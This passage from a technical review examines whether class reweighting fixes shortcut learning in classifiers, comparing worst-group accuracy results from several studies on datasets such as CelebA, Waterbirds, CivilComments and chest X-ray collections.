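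The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, a difference of 3.2 points is about six photographs. The winning runs differed in batch size as well as sampling rate, with 128 photographs per batch for plain training and two for class reweighting. The result fits the predicted moderate gain, but it would also fit no gain.

The evidence for CivilComments is stronger. *WILDS* had already reported that class reweighting produced a similar gain, from 56.0% to 69.2%, and found plain training weakest on toxic comments, the class that benefits from the weights. But the result is sensitive to tuning. Across the five best hyperparameter combinations, class reweighting scored from 52.6% to 68.3%, while plain training stayed between 60.4% and 61.3%.

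The CivilComments scores also use different groups from those in the counts above. Sun and colleagues reran the code and found that it trains with the coarse groups but evaluates on finer ones, which separate the identities. When they used coarse groups throughout, plain training scored 68.2%. Class reweighting ignores identities in training, so the mismatch affects only how it is scored, but it still makes the prediction from four coarse groups less exact. Sun and colleagues did not rerun class reweighting. On the other three datasets, their results for plain training, group subsetting and GroupDRO agree with the originals within the error bars.

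### Why class subsetting did worse

Class subsetting scored lower than class reweighting on all four datasets, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that the random draw may leave out examples from the worst group.

That cannot happen to a group in the rarest class, because subsetting keeps the whole class, including all 1,387 blond men in CelebA and all 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues point out that the risk is to small groups in the common class. In Waterbirds, subsetting cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which could explain why it scores 3.1 points lower than plain training. CelebA has no small group among its non-blond people, and subsetting performs about as well as plain training there.

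This explanation fits CivilComments less well. Subsetting leaves about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity, so no coarse group becomes small. The score still falls by 10.1 points. Some of the finer groups may become small, and subsetting also discards 77% of the training data.

### Labels for the shortcut in training

In theory, group weights should do much better than class weights because they break the link between class and shortcut. The measured advantage is only 1.4 to 1.6 points on three of the datasets, and 4.5 on CivilComments. One reason may be that carefully tuned plain training leaves little to fix. On Waterbirds it reaches 85.5%. Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% with plain training, though they also used a ResNet-50 and chose models by worst-group accuracy. That 22-point difference is larger than any gain from balancing in the table.

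The best method on Waterbirds is group subsetting, which trains on just 224 photographs, 56 from each group. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the remaining data. A small gap between class and group reweighting on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that class weights deal with shortcuts.

MultiNLI is the exception, because GroupDRO beats every other method there by at least 8.4 points. Negation words appear in only 7% of the pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for a shortcut that affects so few examples. Group subsetting would keep only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, whereas GroupDRO can adjust its weights during training based on the losses. Class weights have nothing to correct on this dataset, so the prediction that they have no effect holds.

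### Labels for the shortcut in model selection

Class reweighting needs no shortcut labels in training, but the headline scores depend on having those labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, the mean score fell by 13.1 points for class reweighting and 15.6 for plain training. The drop was largest for class subsetting (24.4 points) and smallest for group subsetting (10.4).

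Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because the worst groups are small. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's test set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Labelling everyone "not blond" would give 86.7% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy.

Without group labels, class reweighting's lead over plain training grows from 2.7 points to 5.2, and class reweighting overtakes group reweighting. This is the comparison that matters most to someone who has no group labels. But Idrissi and colleagues report it only as an average over the four datasets and without error bars, so it is unclear where the larger lead comes from.

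Someone without group labels can select models by worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy, since it requires only class labels. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose among class-balancing methods, and on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy. They did not use it to tune learning rates or stopping times, so it may not recover all of the 13 points.

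## Larger comparisons across many datasets

Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of unequal classes from that of a shortcut, especially when some have both. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on twelve datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Class reweighting gave its largest gains on two datasets with very unequal classes and almost no shortcut. On a dataset with a clear shortcut and nearly equal classes, reweighting changed worst-group accuracy by one point.

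### Twelve datasets

The results below come from the benchmark's hardest setting, in which neither the training data nor the validation data have shortcut labels. Without those labels, methods that would balance groups balance classes instead. For each method, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, kept the one with the highest worst-class accuracy on validation data, and ran it with three random seeds. Most image networks start from a pretrained ResNet-50, and most text networks from BERT.

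Besides the four datasets of the previous section, the benchmark includes four medical datasets and four of photographs. In MIMICNotes, models predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they predict whether a chest X-ray shows any illness, and the groups are defined by race and gender. In CXRMultisite, they predict whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the shortcut is the hospital that took the X-ray. Among the photograph datasets, MetaShift has cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or water. ImageNetBG has nine classes and a test set with changed backgrounds. Living17 has 17 classes of living things and a test set of subtypes missing from training.

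The table orders the datasets by class imbalance, measured as the share of the largest class minus the share of the smallest. Cramér's V measures the association between shortcut and class, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The last three columns give worst-group accuracy for plain training and for ReWeight, the benchmark's name for class weights in the loss.

| Dataset | Gap in class shares | Cramér's V | Plain training | Class weights | Change |
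|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 points | 0.32 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | +0.3 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | 0.01 | 24.2 ± 2.8 | 65.5 ± 1.3 | +41.3 |
| CheXpert | 80 | 0.03 | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 73.7 ± 1.0 | +32.0 |
| CelebA | 70 | 0.31 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 69.6 ± 0.2 | +12.0 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 0.19 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 59.3 ± 1.1 | −3.9 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 0.87 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 71.9 ± 0.6 | +2.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 0.15 | 68.6 ± 0.2 | 67.0 ± 0.4 | −1.6 |
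| MetaShift | 13 | 0.41 | 82.1 ± 0.8 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | +1.0 |
| NICO++ | 3 | 0.20 | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 25.0 ± 0.0 | −10.0 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 0.25 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 64.2 ± 1.9 | −2.2 |
| ImageNetBG | 0 | – | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 0 |
| Living17 | 0 | – | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 0 |

The paper's summary table gives figures for MIMICNotes (80.4 and 84.0), CXRMultisite (50.1 and 61.4) and Living17 (27.7 for both) that differ from the worst-group accuracies in its detailed results. The figures used here come from the detailed results. For Living17, the summary figure is the average accuracy.

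In the detailed figures, class weights raise the mean over the twelve datasets from 49.2% to 55.2%. All of that rise comes from MIMICNotes, CheXpert and CelebA, while the other nine datasets lose 1.5 points on average.

On CheXpert and MIMICNotes, worst-group accuracy rises by about as much as accuracy on the rare class as a whole. One class makes up 90% of CheXpert, so the accuracy on each class can be calculated from the reported average and balanced accuracies. Accuracy on the rare class rises by about 31 points, from about 47% to 78%, while worst-group accuracy rises by 32 points. Accuracy on the common class falls from about 93% to 80%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank the two classes regardless of the threshold, hardly changes on CheXpert (85.4 to 86.2) and stays at 85.2 on MIMICNotes.

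### Where the weights have little or nothing to correct

Class reweighting and plain training have identical scores on ImageNetBG and Living17 because the classes in each dataset are the same size, which makes every class weight 1. With the same seeds and hyperparameters, the two methods train the same network. The detailed results support this explanation, since all ten measures and their standard deviations agree to the last digit. Two other loss-weighting methods in the benchmark also match plain training exactly on both datasets.

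Changing the sampling rates has no systematic effect on these datasets either, but it changes which images the network trains on and when. Average accuracy on Living17 is 31.4% with class-balanced sampling and 27.7% with plain training. Two methods that are equivalent in expectation can therefore differ by nearly four points, even after averaging over three runs. This gap is larger than most of the changes in the table.

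On MultiNLI, where the weights are also almost exactly 1, the 2.2-point drop is most likely noise from training and the hyperparameter search.

The 10-point drop on NICO++ probably comes from very few images, so it may be less serious than it looks. All three runs with class weights score exactly 25.0%, and two other methods score exactly 33.3% in every run. Groups in the test set are supposed to have 50 images, but neither a quarter nor a third of 50 is a whole number. The worst groups must therefore have other sizes, perhaps only a handful of images each. Average accuracy on the dataset is 85.3% with plain training and 85.5% with class weights.

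### A network that follows the hospital

CXRMultisite combines a strong shortcut with extremely unequal classes. It contains X-rays from a hospital in Boston and one at Stanford. About 1.7% of the patients have pneumonia, and 90% of them come from the Boston hospital, while 90% of the healthy patients come from Stanford. The table compares the two trained networks with a hypothetical classifier that looks only at the hospital.

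| | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Class weights | 89.5% | 90.3% | 50.5% | 0.3% |
| Hospital only | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Without class weights, the network predicts that every patient is healthy. With them, it scores almost the same as a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia in every patient from Boston and in nobody from Stanford. As in the earlier example with a 90/10 split, the shortcut determines the prediction once the weights remove the prior term. Balanced accuracy rises by 40 points, which would look like a great success to someone who didn't know which hospital each patient came from.

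### The gains under "spurious correlations"

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods reliably improve worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations and class imbalance. They find little improvement when some attribute values are rare, and none when the test data contain attribute values that were missing from training. The improvement under spurious correlations might seem to contradict the theory, because the methods had no shortcut labels.

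But the benchmark lists only four datasets as having spurious correlations: Waterbirds, CelebA, CXRMultisite and MetaShift. It lists the first three as having class imbalance too. MetaShift comes closest to testing a shortcut alone, because its pictures are split about 56% to 44% between the two classes. Class weights raise worst-group accuracy there by 1.0 point, while class-balanced sampling lowers it by 1.1. Several methods score exactly 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6% in all three runs, which would fit a worst group of 65 pictures. If so, classifying one more of those pictures correctly would raise the score by 1.5 points, which is larger than either change.

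MetaShift alone is a weak test because plain training already reaches 82%, leaving less room for improvement. A comparison with group weights helps because they adjust for the shortcut as well as class sizes. Yang and colleagues report scores for group weights in the setting where shortcut labels are available in training. They selected those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which makes the scores optimistic. The last column therefore compares them with plain training models selected the same way.

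| Dataset | Cramér's V | Gain from class weights | Gain from group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | +2.8 | +17.8 |
| MetaShift | 0.41 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.32 | +0.3 | +19.4 |
| CelebA | 0.31 | +12.0 | +27.1 |
| CheXpert | 0.03 | +32.0 | +25.5 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.01 | +41.3 | +41.8 |

Shortcut labels help a lot on Waterbirds, CXRMultisite and CelebA, but have no clear benefit on the two datasets where the attribute barely predicts the class. On CelebA, class weights achieve slightly less than half the gain of group weights, probably because blond men belong to the rare class.

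Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds still looks like an exception in the benchmark. It raises worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%, although Yang and colleagues balance only the classes. The gain probably comes from using validation images, which in Waterbirds show each species about equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On MetaShift the same method scores 81.4%, slightly below plain training. Classifier retraining, which uses the training images, reaches 76.3% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on MetaShift.

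### Choosing models without shortcut labels

Someone who has no shortcut labels also has to decide when to stop training and which hyperparameters to keep. Yang and colleagues compared 14 validation scores as stopping rules by measuring how much worst-group accuracy each one loses compared with stopping at the best point for the test set. The table gives this drop in percentage points, averaged over many methods.

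| Stop at the best | All twelve datasets | CheXpert | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 6.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Average accuracy | 10.2 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| Calibration error | 17.9 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 20.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is the best selection rule overall. Its advantage over average accuracy is large on CheXpert and CelebA, where the class sizes are very unequal, and tiny on MetaShift, where they are more balanced. Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy is in effect another way of balancing the classes. It can reject a model that neglects the rare class, but it cannot detect one that does well on both classes by using a shortcut. On CXRMultisite, it loses 6.9 points, only slightly less than the 8.2 lost with average accuracy.

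The average drop is small, but class reweighting lost more than ten points on two datasets. When Yang and colleagues chose models using shortcut labels in the validation set, class reweighting scored 81.5% on CelebA and 69.9% on CivilComments. When they used only class labels, it scored 69.6% and 59.3%. On Waterbirds, CheXpert and MetaShift, the scores differed by less than one point.

### Networks trained from scratch

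Pretraining complicates all of these comparisons, because a pretrained network already has features it did not learn from the dataset with the shortcut. Pretraining can have a much larger effect than class weights. With plain training on Waterbirds and no shortcut labels, Yang and colleagues got 49.4% from a vision transformer pretrained on 1.2 million images. The same type of network reached 69.9% with 14 million pretraining images and 82.7% with 3.6 billion.

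*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, by Li, Kumar and Pathak, removes this difference by training every classifier from scratch. They chose models by class-balanced accuracy on data like the training set, without using shortcut labels. Two of their five datasets are new to this report. Camelyon has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images, with test images from a different period than the training images, and is scored on the worst region. The table gives accuracy on the fourth hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

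| Dataset | Plain training | Class balancing | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

Class balancing again helps most on CelebA. It does nothing for Waterbirds, even though plain training leaves far more room for improvement on that dataset than it did with pretrained networks, so the small gain in earlier studies does not seem to be just a ceiling effect. Balancing does not change Camelyon's scores, either under shift or on familiar hospitals, as would happen if its classes were equally common. On FMoW, balancing also lowers accuracy on data like the training set, from 51.1% to 39.3%. Li and colleagues give no error bars for these results. Their explanation is that balancing can help when the class imbalance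 is related to the shortcut, which fits blond men in CelebA.

The generative classifier in the last column learns what the inputs in each class look like, then picks the class that makes a new input most likely. It needs no shortcut labels. An ordinary classifier can fit most training examples using the shortcut alone, and those examples then contribute little to further learning. Li and colleagues argue that a generative model cannot fit examples using the shortcut alone because it has to model the whole input, including the core features. In their measurements on CivilComments, the gradients from majority-group examples quickly shrink towards zero in an ordinary classifier but stay large in a generative one.

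In theory, a perfect generative model would still learn p(a|y) and use the shortcut as evidence, so its advantage must come from how it learns from limited data. This advantage is not guaranteed: in a simulation with a noisier core feature, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The image models also rely on a pretrained encoder. Replacing it with a simple one trained on each dataset lowers the Waterbirds score to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the score of plain training. On CelebA, where class sizes explain much of the problem, class balancing does about as well as the generative classifier.

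### Why studies disagree on CivilComments

Class weights help on CivilComments in some studies and hurt in others. The largest gain is in *WILDS*, whose label-reweighted baseline beats plain training by 13.2 points. The table shows worst-group accuracy in the other comparisons.

| Study | Network at the start | Labels used to choose models | Plain training | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
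| Idrissi and colleagues | Pretrained BERT | Class and shortcut | 61.3% | 67.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pretrained BERT | Class and shortcut | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pretrained BERT | Class only | 63.2% | 59.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Class only | 53.3% | 58.1% |

The two rows from Yang and colleagues use the same data, groups and type of network, so the choice of model alone turns a gain of 6.7 points into a loss of 3.9. Their average and balanced accuracies suggest why. If the test and training sets have the same class shares, we can use these accuracies to calculate how often each network is right on toxic and on harmless comments. The table includes a milder method that uses the square roots of the usual class weights.

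| Method | Labels used to choose models | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Class only | 70% | 89% | 63.2% |
| Square-root weights | Class only | 77% | 84% | 68.6% |
| Full weights | Class and shortcut | 77% | 84% | 69.9% |
| Full weights | Class only | 82% | 80% | 59.3% |

Worst-group accuracy is highest when the network flags somewhat more comments than after plain training, but fewer than would make accuracy equal on the two classes. Past that point, the worst group probably changes from a set of toxic comments to a set of harmless ones that mention a particular identity. Choosing by worst-class accuracy favours equal class accuracies, so on this dataset it leads to a network that flags too many comments. Balancing lowers average accuracy by only half a point in the experiments of Li and colleagues, compared with nearly five in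 those of Yang and colleagues. The network of Li and colleagues may therefore not have reached the point where worst-group accuracy starts to fall.

The studies also define the data and the groups differently. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 269,038 training comments for *WILDS*, but Yang and colleagues list 148,304, even though they say they use the standard split. Their class gap implies that about 17.5% of these are toxic, compared with 11.3% in the full training set. Both the lower count and the higher toxic share would make sense if they kept only comments that mention an identity and counted a comment once for each identity it mentions. The class ratio would then be about 5 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, so class weights would have less imbalance to correct. Sun and colleagues found that finer identity groups lower worst-group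 accuracy.

Pretraining also affects baseline accuracy. In a separate comparison of language models, with plain training and no shortcut labels, Yang and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 65.6% for BERT, 51.8% for the smaller DistilBERT and 14.7% for GPT-2. These differences are larger than any gain from class weights on CivilComments, so a gain measured with one network may not carry over to another.

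## Controlled experiments that vary the shortcut

CelebA, Waterbirds and the other benchmarks differ in class sizes and shortcut strength, among other things, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the shortcut. A controlled experiment can hold the class shares fixed and change only how often the shortcut agrees with the class. When the classes are equally common, class reweighting is the same as plain training, but worst-group accuracy still changes with how often the shortcut agrees with the class.

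### Equal classes and five group ratios

The most direct test is in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues. They asked why refitting a network's final layer on held-out data had raised worst-group accuracy even when those data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected that training pulls the features of each class towards a single point, but only for images the network has trained on. They found little sign of this within the usual training time on any of four datasets. They then tested a simpler explanation, that the held-out data were better balanced than they seemed.

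They removed examples from Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI until the classes were equally large and the smaller group in each class had a chosen size relative to the larger one. This group ratio ranged from 0.05, where the smaller group makes up 4.8% of its class, to 1, where it makes up half. They set the ratio separately for the training data and the retraining data while keeping the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they added the retraining data to the training set of the plainly trained networks.

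Retraining clearly beat plain training only when the retraining data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. When the ratios matched, the two methods had similar worst-group accuracy, most clearly on CivilComments. Refitting the last layer therefore does not by itself remove a shortcut. This supports the earlier explanation that last-layer retraining succeeded on Waterbirds in Yang and colleagues' benchmark because the validation images used for retraining had evenly mixed backgrounds. Average accuracy stayed nearly constant across the ratios, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the effect.

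Hill and colleagues also report the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of plain training and retraining. For each dataset, the table gives the average of five correlation coefficients, one for each group ratio in the retraining data. It also lists the groups that the paper marks as smaller, and the odds ratio between shortcut and class when each class has the same group ratio.

| Dataset | Smaller group in each class | Odds ratio, from group ratio 0.05 to 1 | Mean correlation |
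|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Harmless comments with an identity, toxic comments without | 400 to 1 | 0.997 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 400 to 1 | 0.93 |
| MultiNLI | Pairs with negation, in all three classes | Always 1 | 0.80 |
| CelebA | Men, in both classes | Always 1 | 0.74 |

The experiment changes the association between shortcut and class only in the two datasets with correlations above 0.9. In CelebA and MultiNLI, it varies how common an attribute is, not how well it predicts the class. Men are the smaller group among both blond and non-blond people in CelebA. At a ratio of 0.05, they make up 4.8% of each class, so gender carries no information about hair colour. The same is true of negation words and the classes in MultiNLI.

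This may also help explain why MultiNLI is an exception, with worst-group accuracy falling as the ratio approaches 1. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more of the larger groups than of the smaller ones. Since there is no association to break, moving the ratio towards 1 only replaces ordinary sentence pairs with pairs that contain negation, which has no obvious benefit.

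Keeping the amount of data constant also limits the experiment. Four equal groups from Waterbirds contain at most 224 photographs, and a training set of that size would have about five waterbirds on land at a ratio of 0.05. Some of the drop at low ratios may therefore come from having very few examples of a group rather than from the strength of the shortcut.

### A perfect core feature that the classifier neglects

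A simulation by Idrissi and colleagues shows that plain training can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the class perfectly. Each input has a core feature that always agrees with the class, a shortcut feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with the class, and 1,200 noise features unrelated to the class. If the classes are equally common, as the symmetric design suggests, the shortcut agrees with the class 90% of the time and all class weights are 1.

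By the log-odds arithmetic used earlier, this shortcut should hardly matter. A typical value of the core feature contributes about 89 to the log-odds, while the shortcut contributes at most log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. A classifier that used only the core feature would make about one error in 100 billion.

Idrissi and colleagues scaled the shortcut to four times the size of the core feature, which makes it much faster to learn, and scaled the noise features up even more. The plainly trained model uses the shortcut to classify the majority groups and memorises the remaining examples by their noise. Once it fits the whole training set this way, little error remains from which it could learn to use the core feature. The memorised noise is useless on new data, so worst-group accuracy is poor.

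Cutting every group to the same size breaks the link between the shortcut and the class, and the model then relies on the core feature. Reweighting the groups also works, but only if training stops at the right time. Class weights would have no effect in this setting.

The simulation is another reason for caution about the theory, because with unlimited data the classifier would have used the core feature, leaving no shortcut problem for group weights to solve. Trained networks can rely on a shortcut far more than its log-odds justify, so a dataset's group counts may understate the problem.

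### Changing the shortcut at test time

Sun and colleagues keep the training set fixed and vary the test set instead. In Coloured MNIST, the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the shortcut is the digit's colour, red or green. They define one distribution in which colour always matches the class and another in which it never does, then mix the two in 21 proportions. In the training mixture, 5% of the data comes from the second distribution, so colour matches the class 95% of the time. The test mixtures range from full agreement to full disagreement.

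They repeat the experiment with chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and the shortcut is the patient's sex. About half of the X-rays in the full dataset show an effusion, so this task lacks the class imbalance of the CheXpert task in the earlier benchmark. Sex is easier to detect than effusion. A logistic regression on features from a pretrained network predicts sex with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.973, and effusion with an AUC of 0.861.

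Three kinds of model behave differently as the test mixture changes:

- The plainly trained model does well on mixtures like the training set and steadily worse as the association weakens and then reverses.
- Invariant models, trained on equal-sized groups or with logit adjustment for groups, perform about equally well on every mixture.
- Adapted models estimate the group frequencies from unlabelled test data and correct their predictions to match. Their scores form a U-shape, which touches the invariant models' flat line where the shortcut is uninformative and lies above it elsewhere.

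The 75/25 example from the theory section, with its 80% core feature and 95% shortcut, produces the same U-shape. The table gives the AUC of each kind of model, computed from the exact values of the relevant probabilities. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Shortcut agrees with class at test | Plain training | Core feature only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
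| 75% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

When the shortcut reverses, the adapted model treats it as evidence for the opposite class, while the plain model still treats it as evidence for the class it indicated in training. Class weights would not change any number in the plain training column, because they add the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

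The adapted models use either 64 or 512 unlabelled test examples at a time. With more examples, their results on the coloured digits approach those of a model given the true group frequencies. Without calibration, there is a large gap on CheXpert between the model given the frequencies and those that estimate them.

Adapting to the test data can still be the wrong choice when the goal is to do well on the worst group. CelebA's test set has nearly the same mix of groups as its training set, so an adapted model keeps using gender as evidence of hair color. Sun and colleagues report that adaptation lowers accuracy on blond men from 85% to 51%, while raising it from 91% to 98% on non-blond women and from 95% to 99% on non-blond men.

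Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the method's need for shortcut labels in training by having a second model fill in missing ones. They removed about 94% of the shortcut labels from the training sets and measured worst-group accuracy without test-time adaptation. Accuracy rose slightly on Waterbirds (from 88.4% to 91.3%) and MultiNLI (76.3% to 78.8%), but fell on CelebA (84.7% to 77.2%) and CivilComments (79.3% to 66.6%). A small fraction of the training labels may therefore be enough on some datasets, although the validation sets kept all their shortcut labels.

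### Pneumonia rates at two hospitals

As in CXRMultisite, the hospital that took an X-ray can act as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the models on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana University's network.

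In the original data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays show signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH ones and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

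To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the rate at each hospital varied between datasets. The middle column of the table gives the AUC of ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated from these rates.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
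|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on the training hospitals. In Indiana, it scored best when the two training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia. The gap between the two scores is statistically significant in all four datasets with unequal rates and absent in the one with equal rates. The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain because Indiana's data include only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the dataset with equal rates and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the top row.

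All five datasets have the same class shares, so their class weights would be the same. Each patient with pneumonia would count 19 times as much as one without it, making the two classes equal overall. In the top row, this would raise the weighted pneumonia rate from 9.9% to 68% at Mount Sinai and from 0.1% to 2% at NIH. The odds of pneumonia would still be 110 times as high at Mount Sinai, so the hospital would still strongly predict pneumonia. When both hospitals have the same rate, the hospital no longer helps predict pneumonia, even if that rate is 5% and the classes stay very unequal.

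Hiding the hospital's identity from the network would be difficult. A separate network trained to identify the source hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an image but did not depend on them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

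Balancing pneumonia within each hospital would equalize the rates between hospitals, but it may still leave a shortcut of this kind within one of them. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error. The pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and the departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

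### Label share and alignment as separate parameters

The experiments above vary the shortcut at one fixed class share. Pan and colleagues model both the shortcut and the class share. In their model, each input has a core part and a shortcut part, and both follow normal distributions. The mean of the core part depends on the class, while the mean of the shortcut part depends on the shortcut's value. Two numbers, m₁ and m₂, measure how easy the core feature and the shortcut are to recognise.

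The training set has three parameters. The label share β is the fraction of examples in the positive class, and the alignments α₊ and α₋ are the fractions of positive and negative examples in which the shortcut agrees with the class. These parameters determine the linear classifier with the highest training accuracy, which has a weight τ on the shortcut, relative to the weight on the core feature, and a bias b that shifts its threshold. Its accuracy on a group is

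Φ((m₁ + s·τ·m₂ + y·b) / √(m₁ + τ²·m₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class y is +1 or −1, and s is +1 if the shortcut agrees with the class and −1 if it does not.

If the shortcut agrees with the class exactly half the time in both classes, the equations give τ = 0 for any label share and b = ½ · log(β / (1 − β)), so the label share affects only the threshold. If the classes are equally common and the two alignments are equal and above one half, b is zero but τ is positive, so the classifier uses the shortcut even though its threshold is centred. The table gives solutions for m₁ = m₂ = 2, the values that Pan and colleagues use in their theoretical plots.

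| Label share β | Alignment in both classes | Bias b | Shortcut weight τ | Worst-group accuracy | Mean over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 0 | 0.55 | 71% | 84% |
| 80% | 95% | 0.69 | 0.53 | 56% | 83% |

Class weights change the effective label share to 50% but do not change the alignments. If only the classes are unequal, as in the second row, class weights solve the whole problem. If there is also a shortcut, they move the classifier from the bottom row to the row above it. This raises worst-group accuracy by 15 points, although the weight on the shortcut increases slightly. Group weights would move the classifier to the first row, where worst-group accuracy is 92%.

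The small change in τ comes from the misspecification discussed earlier. A linear classifier cannot match the true log-odds in this model when the shortcut is informative, so its best fit depends slightly on the label share.

In the model, group balance is also sufficient but not necessary for the shortcut weight to be zero. The weight is zero whenever α₊ + α₋ = 1, that is, when each value of the shortcut is as frequent in one class as in the other. If the classes are equal in size and 90% of both landbirds and waterbirds appear on water, the classifier is as accurate on every group as one trained on four equal groups. The CelebA and MultiNLI experiments of Hill and colleagues amount to the same thing. However, the result assumes unlimited data, and a network might learn little about how birds on land look from a real training set that contains few of them.

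Pan and colleagues tested whether unbalanced mixtures can work in practice. They trained networks on 343 combinations of label share and alignments, using versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and a dataset of cars on urban and rural backgrounds. On all four datasets, many unbalanced mixtures did about as well as full balance. On their version of Waterbirds, the best mixture had a mean group accuracy of 96.6%, against 95.3% for full balance. Some of that lead is probably luck, since 96.6% is the best of 343 single runs.

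Pan and colleagues also use the model to decide what data to collect next. From a given starting mixture, they calculate which changes in β, α₊ and α₋ would raise mean group accuracy fastest, then add or remove examples to make those changes. They compared this with moving straight towards four equal groups, from three starting mixtures on each dataset. After 15 steps, their method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. For mean group accuracy, the difference was statistically significant in 7 of the 12. The starting mixtures favoured their method, because they chose ones where the theory predicted a substantial advantage.

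## Experiments on how classes are balanced and how long training runs

In the earlier examples where class weights changed the trained classifier, the classes overlapped, so any classifier had to make some mistakes. But a large network may make no mistakes on its training set. Class weights make some mistakes count more than others in the loss, so they matter less as training removes the mistakes. Discarding examples works differently because it changes the data the network trains on. Loss weights, sampling rates and subsetting are equivalent in expectation, but after long training they can lead to very different worst-group accuracies.

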